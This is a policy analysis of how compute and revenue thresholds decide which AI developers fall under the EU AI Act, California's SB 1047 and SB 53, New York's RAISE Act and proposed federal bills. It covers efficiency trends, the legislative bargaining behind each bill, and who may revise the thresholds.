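Tenfold is probably the best current estimate, although the article's author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Few developers publish their compute totals, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, which makes comparisons over long periods difficult. At the two ends of the 80 percent range, matching a 10^26 FLOP model after two years would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP or 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The lower figure is below even the EU's threshold for general-purpose models.

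Small developers may not benefit as much as these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. These were the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text used to train it. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern continues at the frontier, a developer needs a lot of compute to get the full benefit of new methods, and a compute threshold will become outdated more slowly than the table suggests. But the largest of these experiments used 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of California's threshold.

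Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found a slower rate. They trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data cut the compute needed for the same performance 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The combined reduction is about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year. Leading laboratories may well be improving faster, since the experiments stopped at 10^19 FLOP and left out post-training and private data. Even at this slower rate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model two years later with about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

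### Gains from post-training

Newer frontier models can also do better with less training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI concentrated on post-training for GPT-5 because it brought large gains for a small amount of compute. The table below combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with capability scores from Ho and colleagues.

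| Model | Estimated training compute | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.09 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | Less than GPT-4.5 | 2.65 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (a guess) | 2.26 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.51 |

If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, the weakest and the strongest of these models were both below California's threshold. GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with at most about an eighth as much training compute as Grok 4.

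Figures on pretraining loss support the same conclusion. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, on a different scale from the one above. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from OpenAI's data that almost all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for the larger GPT-4.5.

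This may have been a temporary phase. Epoch AI expected later GPT models to use more compute again, and OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

If the change came mainly from OpenAI finding more efficient methods, capable models will fall below a fixed compute threshold sooner than past trends suggest. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, that two years of research produced results at once and OpenAI then scaled up its training runs after a long delay. In that case, some of the improvement came from compute, which would remain a reasonable guide to capability.

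### From capability to danger

A model's general capability is a fairly good guide to its particular skills. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number in Ho and colleagues' scale explained an average of 81 percent of the variation in scores. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Attacking software takes similar skills, so two models with the same general score could differ considerably in how much they help an attacker.

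Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* on an Epoch AI experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model analysed security patches that had not yet reached users and identified the weaknesses those patches fixed. Although the experiment took place in a controlled setting, it shows that a model anyone can download can carry out serious cyberattacks. The result covers only one model, so it can't show how much training compute such attacks require.

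To test the thresholds properly, evaluators would need to give the same dangerous tasks to models on both sides of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, with the same tools, time and inference budget. They would also need reliable compute totals, which most developers of models above 10^25 FLOP don't publish. General capability scores are a weaker substitute. If dangerous skills followed general capability in 2025, GPT-5 was at least as dangerous as Grok 4, yet only Grok 4 was above the 10^26 threshold.

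Danger also depends on how a developer releases its model, which the compute total doesn't reflect. Ansari cites a stronger objection by the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the relation between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. For language models trained with similar methods, the evidence on general capability doesn't support so strong an objection, but it does support her point that the relation is unstable over time.

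### Capability inherited from another model

DistilBERT, an early example of distillation cited by Epoch AI, kept 97 percent of the original model's capability with about 3 percent of the compute. At that ratio, a model distilled from a 10^26 FLOP model would need about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. DistilBERT was very small by current standards, so the ratio may be quite different for frontier models. But distillation changes the relation between compute and capability enough that Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of the rate of progress.

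If training the original model takes more than 10^26 FLOP, a compute threshold at that level covers the first developer to reach a dangerous capability but can miss developers who later get that capability from the model. New York's original RAISE Act tried to narrow this gap, which matters most for outside developers because they may have neither the original developer's test results nor its safeguards.

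### Capability bought with inference compute

Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that works longer on each question or makes many attempts. The figures are illustrative, but they show how much a measure based only on training compute could miss.

In a 2026 taxonomy of inference-time governance, Ansari finds that the EU AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and the UK's emerging voluntary code all base duties on training compute and do not address inference. The comparison omits California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose compute tests also count only training.

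The taxonomy also rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models. Commercial providers already use the technology behind fifteen of them, although often not in a form reliable enough for regulators. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five. None of the mechanisms is adequate against a state that runs the models itself, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model.

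Inference is harder to monitor than training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. But if a dangerous task needs a huge amount of inference compute, he notes, only large clusters could supply it, and governments might already be monitoring those. This constraint weakens as inference gets cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the cost of the Firefox attacks fell at the same rate, one that cost $1,000 would cost about $77 a year later.

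### Narrow models

The amount of compute used to train chatbots is a poor guide to the danger of models trained for one scientific field. A biology model trained on genetic sequences doesn't need to learn to write essays or computer programs, so it can become highly capable in biology with less compute.

Governments have tried to account for this with lower thresholds, but they disagree about how much lower. Biden's executive order set its threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at a thousandth of the general one. The US Treasury's rule on investments in Chinese AI companies, which Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe, prohibits certain deals involving models above 10^25 FLOP, or above 10^24, only a tenth as much, if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler estimate that specialised biology tools need about a hundredth of the general level of compute,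 which falls between the two ratios.

SB 53 has no separate biology threshold, and lowering its compute threshold would not by itself bring specialized biology models under the law. As Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain, a frontier model under SB 53 must be trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. A model that can only design proteins would not meet those conditions even if it were trained with 10^27 FLOP. A legislature that wanted to cover such models would have to define them separately and then decide how dangerous they are, which can't be determined from their training compute.

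### A first filter or the only trigger

Heim and Koessler defend compute as an easily applied first filter, to be followed by closer tests, and Ansari likewise calls thresholds a useful "pre-screen". Bommasani and colleagues are more critical of compute, though they call thresholds in general "often imperfect but necessary tools".

Compute has practical advantages for this purpose. In Ansari's summary of the case made by Heim and others, it is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of chips and a lot of power. It is quantifiable, because regulators can express it as a number. It is also excludable, meaning governments can deny people access to advanced chips, though this matters more for export controls than for deciding who has to write a safety plan.

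The scaling evidence supports using compute to select which frontier models to test for new dangers. When developers use similar methods, the models trained with the most compute tend to be the most capable. Closer tests can then clear a large model that is harmless.

But further tests can't correct the opposite error, because nobody is required to test a model that the filter missed. The clearest example in the data above is GPT-5, the highest-scoring model of its time. A threshold of 10^26 would apparently have missed it, though the EU's lower threshold would probably have covered it. Such errors matter more under SB 53, where compute alone determines which models of this kind are frontier models, than in the EU, where the Commission can also designate models individually.

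In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers compare models by pretraining loss, which would register improvements in pretraining methods, and use the results in shared safety standards. If a developer matched the loss of a 10^26 FLOP model with only 10^25 FLOP, a compute threshold would understate its model's capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, sees value in the idea but objects that loss ignores reinforcement learning (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). GPT-4o and o3 would look almost equal by pretraining loss. Training compute at least includes the operations used for reinforcement learning, even if it understates their effect. Loss also depends on the test data and on how each model splits text, as Mowshowitz points out, so legislators could not easily apply one number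 to every company.

The underlying choice in the dispute between Anthropic and Sacks is whether a threshold should follow the frontier or a fixed level of capability. The growth and efficiency estimates show how far each kind of threshold would have to move. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that growth continued for two years, a 10^26 FLOP threshold meant to cover only the newest frontier models would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^27. A threshold meant to keep covering every model as capable as the original 10^26 ones would have to fall to 10^24 over the same period, using Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency gains. DeepSeek-V3 would be above that lower threshold, as would many models that pose no serious danger.

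## Whether narrower coverage helped the bills pass

A threshold that predicts danger poorly may still be useful if it helps a bill pass. Sponsors of frontier AI legislation kept exempting more developers as they revised their bills, and the usual explanation is that they accepted narrower laws to win votes. A start-up that a bill no longer covers has less reason to fight it, and a legislator who worries about start-ups has one less reason to vote against it.

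Narrowing a bill's coverage wins over only those opponents who object mainly to whom it covers. Exempting smaller developers gives nothing to Google, which would still be covered, or to people who think states should leave frontier AI to Congress. Several of the best-funded opponents of these bills belonged to one of those two groups.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage concession | $100 million cost test, then a $10 million floor for fine-tuners | $100 million revenue test, then $500 million | California's thresholds replace the cost test |
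| Who had asked | Start-up founders and open-source developers; Anthropic suggested the $10 million | Anthropic suggested the $100 million; who wanted $500 million is unclear | Governor Hochul |
| Who then changed position | Anthropic, partly | Anthropic | Hochul, who had threatened a veto |
| Votes before the concession | Senate 32–1 | Senate 37–0, on a very different text | Both chambers passed the bill |
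| Votes after it | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 | Legislators passed the agreed amendments |
| Governor | Vetoed | Signed | Signed |

### SB 1047 lost votes as it shrank

The California Senate first passed SB 1047 in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill then had neither the cost test nor the floor for fine-tuners. When it came back to the Senate on August 29, it covered fewer developers, but senators approved it by 30 votes to 9, with eight more votes against it than in May (FastDemocracy, 2024).

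The comparison is imperfect because the Assembly had also changed the duties, for instance by requiring outside audits, and opponents had three months to organise. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, lists former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, Democrats on the House science committee and the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng among the critics. If the exemptions won any votes in the Senate, the bill lost more for other reasons.

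Ghaffary (2024) reported that the Assembly voted 41 to 9 on the day, and 41 is the smallest possible majority in a chamber of 80. The official count is 48 to 16, presumably because members added their votes afterwards.

Big companies also still disapproved of the bill after the August amendments. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reports this of both Meta and Google. Meta had told legislators that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google had told them it would make the state "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Their continued disapproval is unsurprising, since neither was likely to escape a $100 million cost test.

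Raising the threshold would not have answered OpenAI's objection, which had nothing to do with coverage. On August 21, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill and said that it supported federal regulation. Wiener replied that the company "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

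The start-up investors' opposition is harder to explain, because nearly all the start-ups they back would have been exempt from June onwards, as Wiener repeatedly pointed out. Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies, signed a letter with more than 130 founders warning that "vague language" could "kill California tech". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill to the end. Ghaffary reports that both firms had lobbyists working on the bill.

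Some people whose companies the bill would have covered came to support it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building very large models, wrote on August 26 that California should "probably pass" the bill. Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* (2024) collects this and other late reactions. Coverage was therefore a poor guide to which side a company or its backers took.

### What moved Anthropic

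Anthropic is the only company known to have changed its formal position in response to amendments. In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support SB 1047 as written but would support it if legislators made a long list of changes. Most of these concerned enforcement. Anthropic wanted to limit the state's power to sue before any harm occurred, and to drop both the planned regulator and a rule requiring cloud providers to collect information about their customers. It accepted the thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million.

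Anthropic asked that a state agency be able to raise the compute threshold, which would have narrowed the bill's coverage further over time. It also wanted fine-tuners to become responsible for a model only if they spent $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Legislators adopted the $10 million figure but kept the separate condition of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which cost about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour. At that price, fine-tuners could spend more before becoming responsible under the final bill than under Anthropic's proposal if the original model had cost less than $420 million, and less if it had cost more.

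A month later, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain and did not formally endorse the bill. It noted that the thresholds would affect large laboratories while "largely exempting smaller players", so coverage counted in the bill's favour. But the thresholds for new models had not changed since July, when Anthropic refused to support the bill. The main changes since then were to enforcement.

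Consumer Watchdog nevertheless counted Anthropic among the companies that still disliked the bill, which is hard to reconcile with the letter. It was right, though, that the amendments had won over few other companies.

A company that changed sides could also lose business. Mowshowitz quotes Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, telling Anthropic that "your API customers will notice how decelerationist you are". Other companies pay to use Anthropic's models through its API (a software interface), and many of them are start-ups of the kind Y Combinator funds.

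Anthropic and Mowshowitz disagree about why the opposition grew so large. Anthropic thinks the bill's supporters took too long to address burdens that did little to prevent catastrophes. Mowshowitz blames a well-funded campaign by Andreessen Horowitz and others, most of whom, he thinks, would have opposed any bill. He points out that critics even helped remove the limited duty exemption, which could only have reduced the bill's reach.

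If Mowshowitz is right, Wiener was making concessions to people who were never going to accept them. On Anthropic's account, earlier concessions could have worked, but changes to duties and enforcement would probably have helped more than narrower coverage.

### What opponents said once small firms were exempt

The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which the Chamber and other trade groups sent to legislators shortly before the final votes, argued that the bill was "not limited to large developers" because it would also affect start-ups, which could lose access to the latest models. The Chamber compared the bill's liability rules to holding an engine designer liable for any dangerous vehicle someone later builds around the engine.

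The comparison overstates developers' liability under the bill, which by then covered only harms they had caused or materially enabled. But the worry about supply was reasonable, and no exemption for start-ups could have addressed it. To reassure a start-up that depended on Meta's models, Wiener would have had to exempt Meta, or at least change what Meta was liable for.

The Chamber also argued that the bill was too narrow, because cheaper and more efficient models could cause the same harms "unchecked". Each exemption strengthened this argument, and raising a threshold to answer the Chamber's first complaint has the same effect.

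Some also feared that an exemption would not last. Anthropic's July letter said it was reasonable to worry that a new agency with wide discretion might end up harming start-ups and independent developers. Wiener responded with a dollar floor for fine-tuners that no agency could change, and Calvin described the floor as permanent. From the New World dismissed a related concession, the abolition of the planned regulator, as a change "in name only" because an existing agency would take over some of the regulator's work. The episode suggests that promises about scope persuade opponents only if they are hard to reverse, but such promises also stop a regulator from correcting a threshold that turns out to be wrong.

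Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which develop or support open-source AI, raised the opposite problem. They argued that compute thresholds would become obsolete, Andrews reports in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. A permanent threshold would make this problem worse.

Finally, the Chamber and OpenAI wanted a national approach rather than a different law in every state. Exempting smaller companies does little to address this objection, since the companies that would have to follow fifty laws are mostly the large ones that remain covered. Some critics also objected to legislating against catastrophes that have not happened. In Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, a spokesman for the technology trade group said the bill had more in common with "Blade Runner or The Terminator than the real world".

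### SB 53 and the revenue test

SB 53 seems at first to show that exemptions help a bill pass. Wiener accepted a revenue test, the bill passed, and the governor signed it. It also faced less registered opposition than SB 1047 had. By June 2024, 19 organisations had registered against SB 1047 and two more opposed it unless it was amended. In September 2025, five organisations opposed SB 53 and four more opposed it unless it was amended, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

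But most of the groups that registered opposition to SB 1047 and not to SB 53 had never been at risk of coverage. They included associations of land-title companies, fuel retailers and suppliers of traffic barricades, whose members were not going to train frontier models. Another was the Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns against expansive liability. SB 53 created no new liability for damage caused by a model, so the change in duties explains that group's absence better than the revenue test does.

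The timing is also evidence against the idea that the revenue test helped the bill pass. The analysis for the July 16 hearing by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) shows that the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had softened their position from "oppose" to "oppose unless amended" before the test existed. They held the same position in September, after legislators had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, but the Chamber's witness confirmed its position at the September hearing.

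The Chamber and two other trade groups objected to the revenue test. In their letter, they asked for a focus on "model risk, not developer size", but overlooked the lighter duties that the September text gave smaller developers. It is surprising that business lobbyists argued against an exemption for small businesses, but the argument makes sense for associations whose large members would have the full duties either way.

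OpenAI, Meta, Google, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator do not appear on the committee's list of supporters and opponents. According to the CalMatters transcript of the hearing, vice chair Diane Dixon asked Wiener why the large platforms were taking no position, and he said he couldn't speak for them. The companies may have thought the bill harmless, or preferred to let trade associations object.

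Anthropic did change its position after a coverage concession, and endorsed SB 53. The company had suggested the $100 million figure, and its support letter praised the exemptions for smaller companies. The letter also praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year’s efforts", a complaint Anthropic had made in 2024. Anthropic would have the full duties under either revenue figure, so it was asking for relief for other companies.

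### Votes on the two California bills

The Senate approved the final SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Its final vote on SB 1047 had been nearly the same, at 30 to 9, although Wiener had since dropped most of what the industry disliked and exempted companies with up to $500 million in revenue from the full duties. The earlier 37 to 0 vote on SB 53, in May 2025, is weak evidence about the effect of coverage, because the bill then dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster.

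In the Assembly, votes in favour rose from 48 to 59 and votes against fell from 16 to 7. The revenue test may explain some of this shift, but Californians had elected a new Assembly between the two votes, and the bills differed in many other ways.

SB 53 had much lighter penalties and fewer duties than SB 1047. SB 1047 allowed fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $100 million and $300 million for a $1 billion training run. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. Wiener had also dropped the duties to test models and to be able to shut them down, along with the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. In September he also dropped the requirement for independent audits.

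SB 53 also drew on the expert report. Fei-Fei Li, one of the three leaders of the working group behind the report, was someone From the New World had listed among the academic opponents of SB 1047. A legislator who had hesitated in 2024 because prominent scientists opposed the bill could now vote for one based partly on the work of one of those scientists. This probably helped SB 53 pass more than any revenue threshold did, though nobody has measured either effect.

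Dixon's case shows how hard it is to tell whether exemptions influenced votes. She asked Wiener whether the bill might stifle innovation, a concern that an exemption helps to address, but she also asked about dangerous developers below the revenue line, which was an argument against exempting them. The next day she voted for the bill on the Assembly floor.

### The governors' price

Both California bills had enough votes to pass the legislature, but Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Its supporters were six votes short of the 54 they would have needed in the Assembly to override him. Newsom was therefore the person whom concessions most needed to persuade.

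When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he complained that it overlooked smaller models that might be just as dangerous. If he meant this, the exemptions had not helped the bill. Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which placed its main duties on even fewer developers. Either he cared less about coverage than his veto message suggests, or the lighter duties and the expert report outweighed that concern.

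Newsom's administration had also negotiated over SB 53's final amendments, which raised the revenue threshold but added the lighter duties for smaller developers. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), described the law as "commonsense guardrails" that would build trust while continuing to spur innovation.

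Both chambers of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with its cost test in June 2025, so the later switch to California's thresholds cannot have won those votes. Hochul asked for the switch, among other changes, in return for signing the bill.

New York's procedure gave her bargaining power. By tradition, legislative leaders hold a controversial bill until the governor requests it, so she could wait until the end of the year. She had done this with a ban on non-compete agreements that passed in June 2023, vetoing it that December. MultiState estimates that she obtained chapter amendments on about one bill in seven, more than any of her predecessors. Legislators are not formally obliged to pass the amendments once she has signed the original bill, but none have broken such a deal.

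Hochul obtained uniformity more than narrower coverage. The new thresholds eased the duties of some developers but extended coverage to others. Large developers benefited from uniformity, which the earlier exemptions for small firms had not provided.

The sponsors seem to have lost little support by making the concessions. The committee's list for SB 1047 had 39 supporters, and its list for SB 53 had more than 50, though Encode appears three times. Redwood Research, Apart Research and other AI safety groups backed both bills, so they were evidently willing to accept a law that covered fewer companies.

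### Preemption in the 2026 federal bills

They have been much less willing to give up state law. Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, can help even developers too large for any size exemption. Answering to one government instead of several can save them money and reduce their legal risk.

SB 53 contains a small version of this trade. The Assembly's privacy committee listed changes meant "to address opposition concerns", including a clause that prevents cities and counties from regulating frontier models. Wiener told the September hearing that one federal rule would ideally apply everywhere, but that he did not expect Congress to pass one soon.

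Republicans in Congress first pursued preemption without a federal safety law to replace the state ones. In September 2025, a moratorium on state AI rules was "back in play", according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025). In exchange for preemption, the 2026 bills would subject the largest developers to outside evaluation under federal law. Hashim reports that both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, while leaving laws on child safety and some other subjects alone.

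Preemption makes the choice of threshold more important. A start-up with a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model and little revenue or research spending now has the lighter duties in all three states, but it would have none under Anthropic's framework. If Congress adopted that framework and barred the states from regulating frontier developers of any size, nobody could require this start-up even to report a serious incident. Without preemption, the states' rules would still apply to developers that the federal law didn't cover.

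Anthropic's draft goes further than the FRONTIER Act by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, who had presented the August 2024 concessions on SB 1047 as reasonable, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He thought it would probably make court orders against dangerous models harder to get than they are now.

### Whether a narrow law can grow

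Supporters of a narrow law can argue that it is easier to extend a working law than to pass an ambitious one. SB 53 allows for extension. Its findings state that smaller developers may become dangerous, and from 2027 a state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year. Wiener also argued that passing the bill would send a "very, very loud signal" to the rest of the country, and New York and Illinois later copied much of it.

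So far, however, legislators have added duties without widening coverage. Illinois added annual audits but used California's thresholds, and New York dropped its own tests to match them. Newsom's November 2026 proposal would make California's duties much stricter but is not known to lower the revenue threshold.

Copying thresholds from state to state makes them harder to change. If California lowered its revenue test to $100 million, a developer with $300 million in revenue would have full duties there and lighter ones in New York and Illinois. That would bring back the kind of mismatch Hochul wanted to remove. Companies between the old and new thresholds would have a new reason to lobby, while those already above the old one would gain little from helping the sponsor.

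Federal preemption would close off this route. Hashim points out that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, told him that if Congress is going to displace state safety laws, "the least you can do" is create a federal regime that can evolve.

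## Who may change a threshold after a law is passed

A compute threshold that nobody can change will still cover more developers as training runs grow, and it will miss a growing number of capable models as methods improve. Legislators can correct for both by letting someone revise the figure, but then a company below the threshold can't be sure of staying there. For example, a laboratory might plan to train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold in all three state laws. If an agency could lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 before the release, the laboratory might unexpectedly have to report incidents or write a safety framework.

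The power to revise the thresholds was contested along with the figures themselves. In 2023 the European Parliament thought the criteria for the AI Act's top tier too important to leave to the Commission. In 2024 Anthropic wanted a state agency to be able to raise SB 1047's compute threshold. In 2025 California's legislators took a power of revision away from the state's Attorney General.

The experts whom Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto wanted laws to include a way to update the threshold values and "to change the metrics altogether" (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Legislators have mostly given agencies narrower powers than that.

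| Law or bill | Who can revise coverage | What they can revise | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The 10^25 figure; it can also add benchmarks | Up or down |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, with an expert board's approval | Compute figures only | Up or down |
| SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | Any part of the definitions | Up or down |
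| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Compute, revenue and spending figures | Up only |

### The Commission's power over 10^25

In the current text on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51* states that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change limited parts of a law without putting a new law through Parliament and the Council. The legislators plainly expected it to use this power, since *Recital 111* describes the figure as an "initial threshold" that "should be adjusted over time".

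Article 51(3) is less clear about whether the threshold should rise or fall. It gives two examples of developments that might justify a change, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise the figure and algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 97*, the Commission must consult experts from every member state before it adopts a delegated act, and must then notify Parliament and the Council. Either body can block the act by objecting to it, and either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. That power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*. This arrangement settled the 2023 dispute about delegation by having legislators set the first threshold and letting the Commission replace it.

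Since then, the pressure has been to raise the figure. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, was among the experts who supported a revision, and the Commission's outside experts had recommended 10^26. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025.

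A threshold of 10^26 would also have helped many companies outside Europe. Ten of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's June 2025 list, including Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Meta, would have had no listed model above it. Their most advanced models could still have belonged to the systemic-risk class, but without the presumption, the Commission would have had to establish their high-impact capabilities itself.

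Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change seven months after the planned briefing. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the omnibus amendments, keeps the 10^25 threshold.

There was no sign of a proposal in November either. National representatives met as the AI Board on 18 November, and Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* mentions no discussion of the threshold. Five days later, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Act's scientific panel discussed its first areas of work: evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons risks and loss of control. Both accounts are short, so officials may be preparing a proposal they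 haven't announced. On the public record, the Commission has neither used its power to change the 10^25 threshold nor formally proposed to.

The European Commission can also change which models are covered without changing the threshold, by revising its guidelines on what counts toward the compute total. Parliament and the Council cannot veto those guidelines.

### California replaces an agency with an adviser

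The final SB 1047 required California's Government Operations Agency to issue new regulations on the compute thresholds by January 1, 2027, according to Inside Global Tech. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, made up of AI and safety experts, had to approve them. The agency could not change the $100 million floor for new models or the $10 million floor for fine-tuning.

The agency could have moved the compute thresholds in either direction, but the dollar floors would have made lowering them nearly pointless. At the price trend used earlier, $100 million would buy about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP by January 2027. Lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP at that point would have covered no additional new models, because any new model trained with less than 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP would have cost less than $100 million. Raising it to 10^27 would have exempted every new model trained with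 between 1.6 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

The agency would have had slightly more room to lower the fine-tuning threshold, from 3 × 10^25 to about 1.6 × 10^25, before the $10 million floor became the binding limit. In practice, its power would have been close to what Anthropic had asked for, an agency that could raise the threshold. This posed little risk to small developers. It was a disadvantage for people worried about dangerous models that cost less than $100 million, since only the legislature could have brought those under the bill.

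The July 2025 versions of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power in September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the deletion among the concessions to the bill's opponents but doesn't say which opponents asked for it. One reasonable objection is that the Attorney General also enforces the law, so the same office would have decided which developers were covered and then sued them. Californians elect their Attorney General, so the usual complaint about unelected officials fits less well.

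In place of this power, the legislature gave the California Department of Technology a duty to advise. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the department must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies, and consider other jurisdictions' standards. The department's existing work includes approving and overseeing the state's own IT projects, so it will probably need outside help with frontier models.

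The department may recommend replacing compute or revenue with a test of capability, which goes further than the Commission's power to amend its compute figure and "supplement" it with benchmarks. But California's thresholds change only if the legislature passes a bill. A developer with $300 million in revenue will therefore not move into the upper tier unless its revenue grows or the legislature changes the threshold in a public vote.

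That certainty comes with delay. If the department recommends a lower compute threshold on January 1, 2027, and legislators adopt it that year, the new figure would ordinarily take effect on January 1, 2028. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in a year, so the figure could be well out of date by the time it takes effect. As of early December 2026, the department's first deadline had not arrived, so the arrangement was untested.

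### New York and Illinois

The same committee noted that New York's June 2025 bill had no built-in way to revise its definitions. Yet New York is the only place that has replaced a frontier law's thresholds after the governor signed it, which it did through amendments about three months later.

The legislature made that change itself, to match California. Chips and training methods had not changed enough in three months to require it. The episode shows that a legislature can revise a threshold quickly when it has a political reason, but it offers little evidence about whether one would keep up with changes in the technology.

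Illinois also put its figures in the statute, where its General Assembly can amend them by an ordinary bill. Both states copied California's numbers instead of referring to California's law, so a change to California's numbers would not automatically change theirs.

### A federal power that only goes up

Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, after public notice and comment, but could not lower them. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the thresholds as adjustable by rule as technology evolves, but a rule could only raise them.

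In the U.S. House text, the Under Secretary must set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and no others. The Under Secretary must consider better algorithms and hardware, training costs, and inflation. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons.

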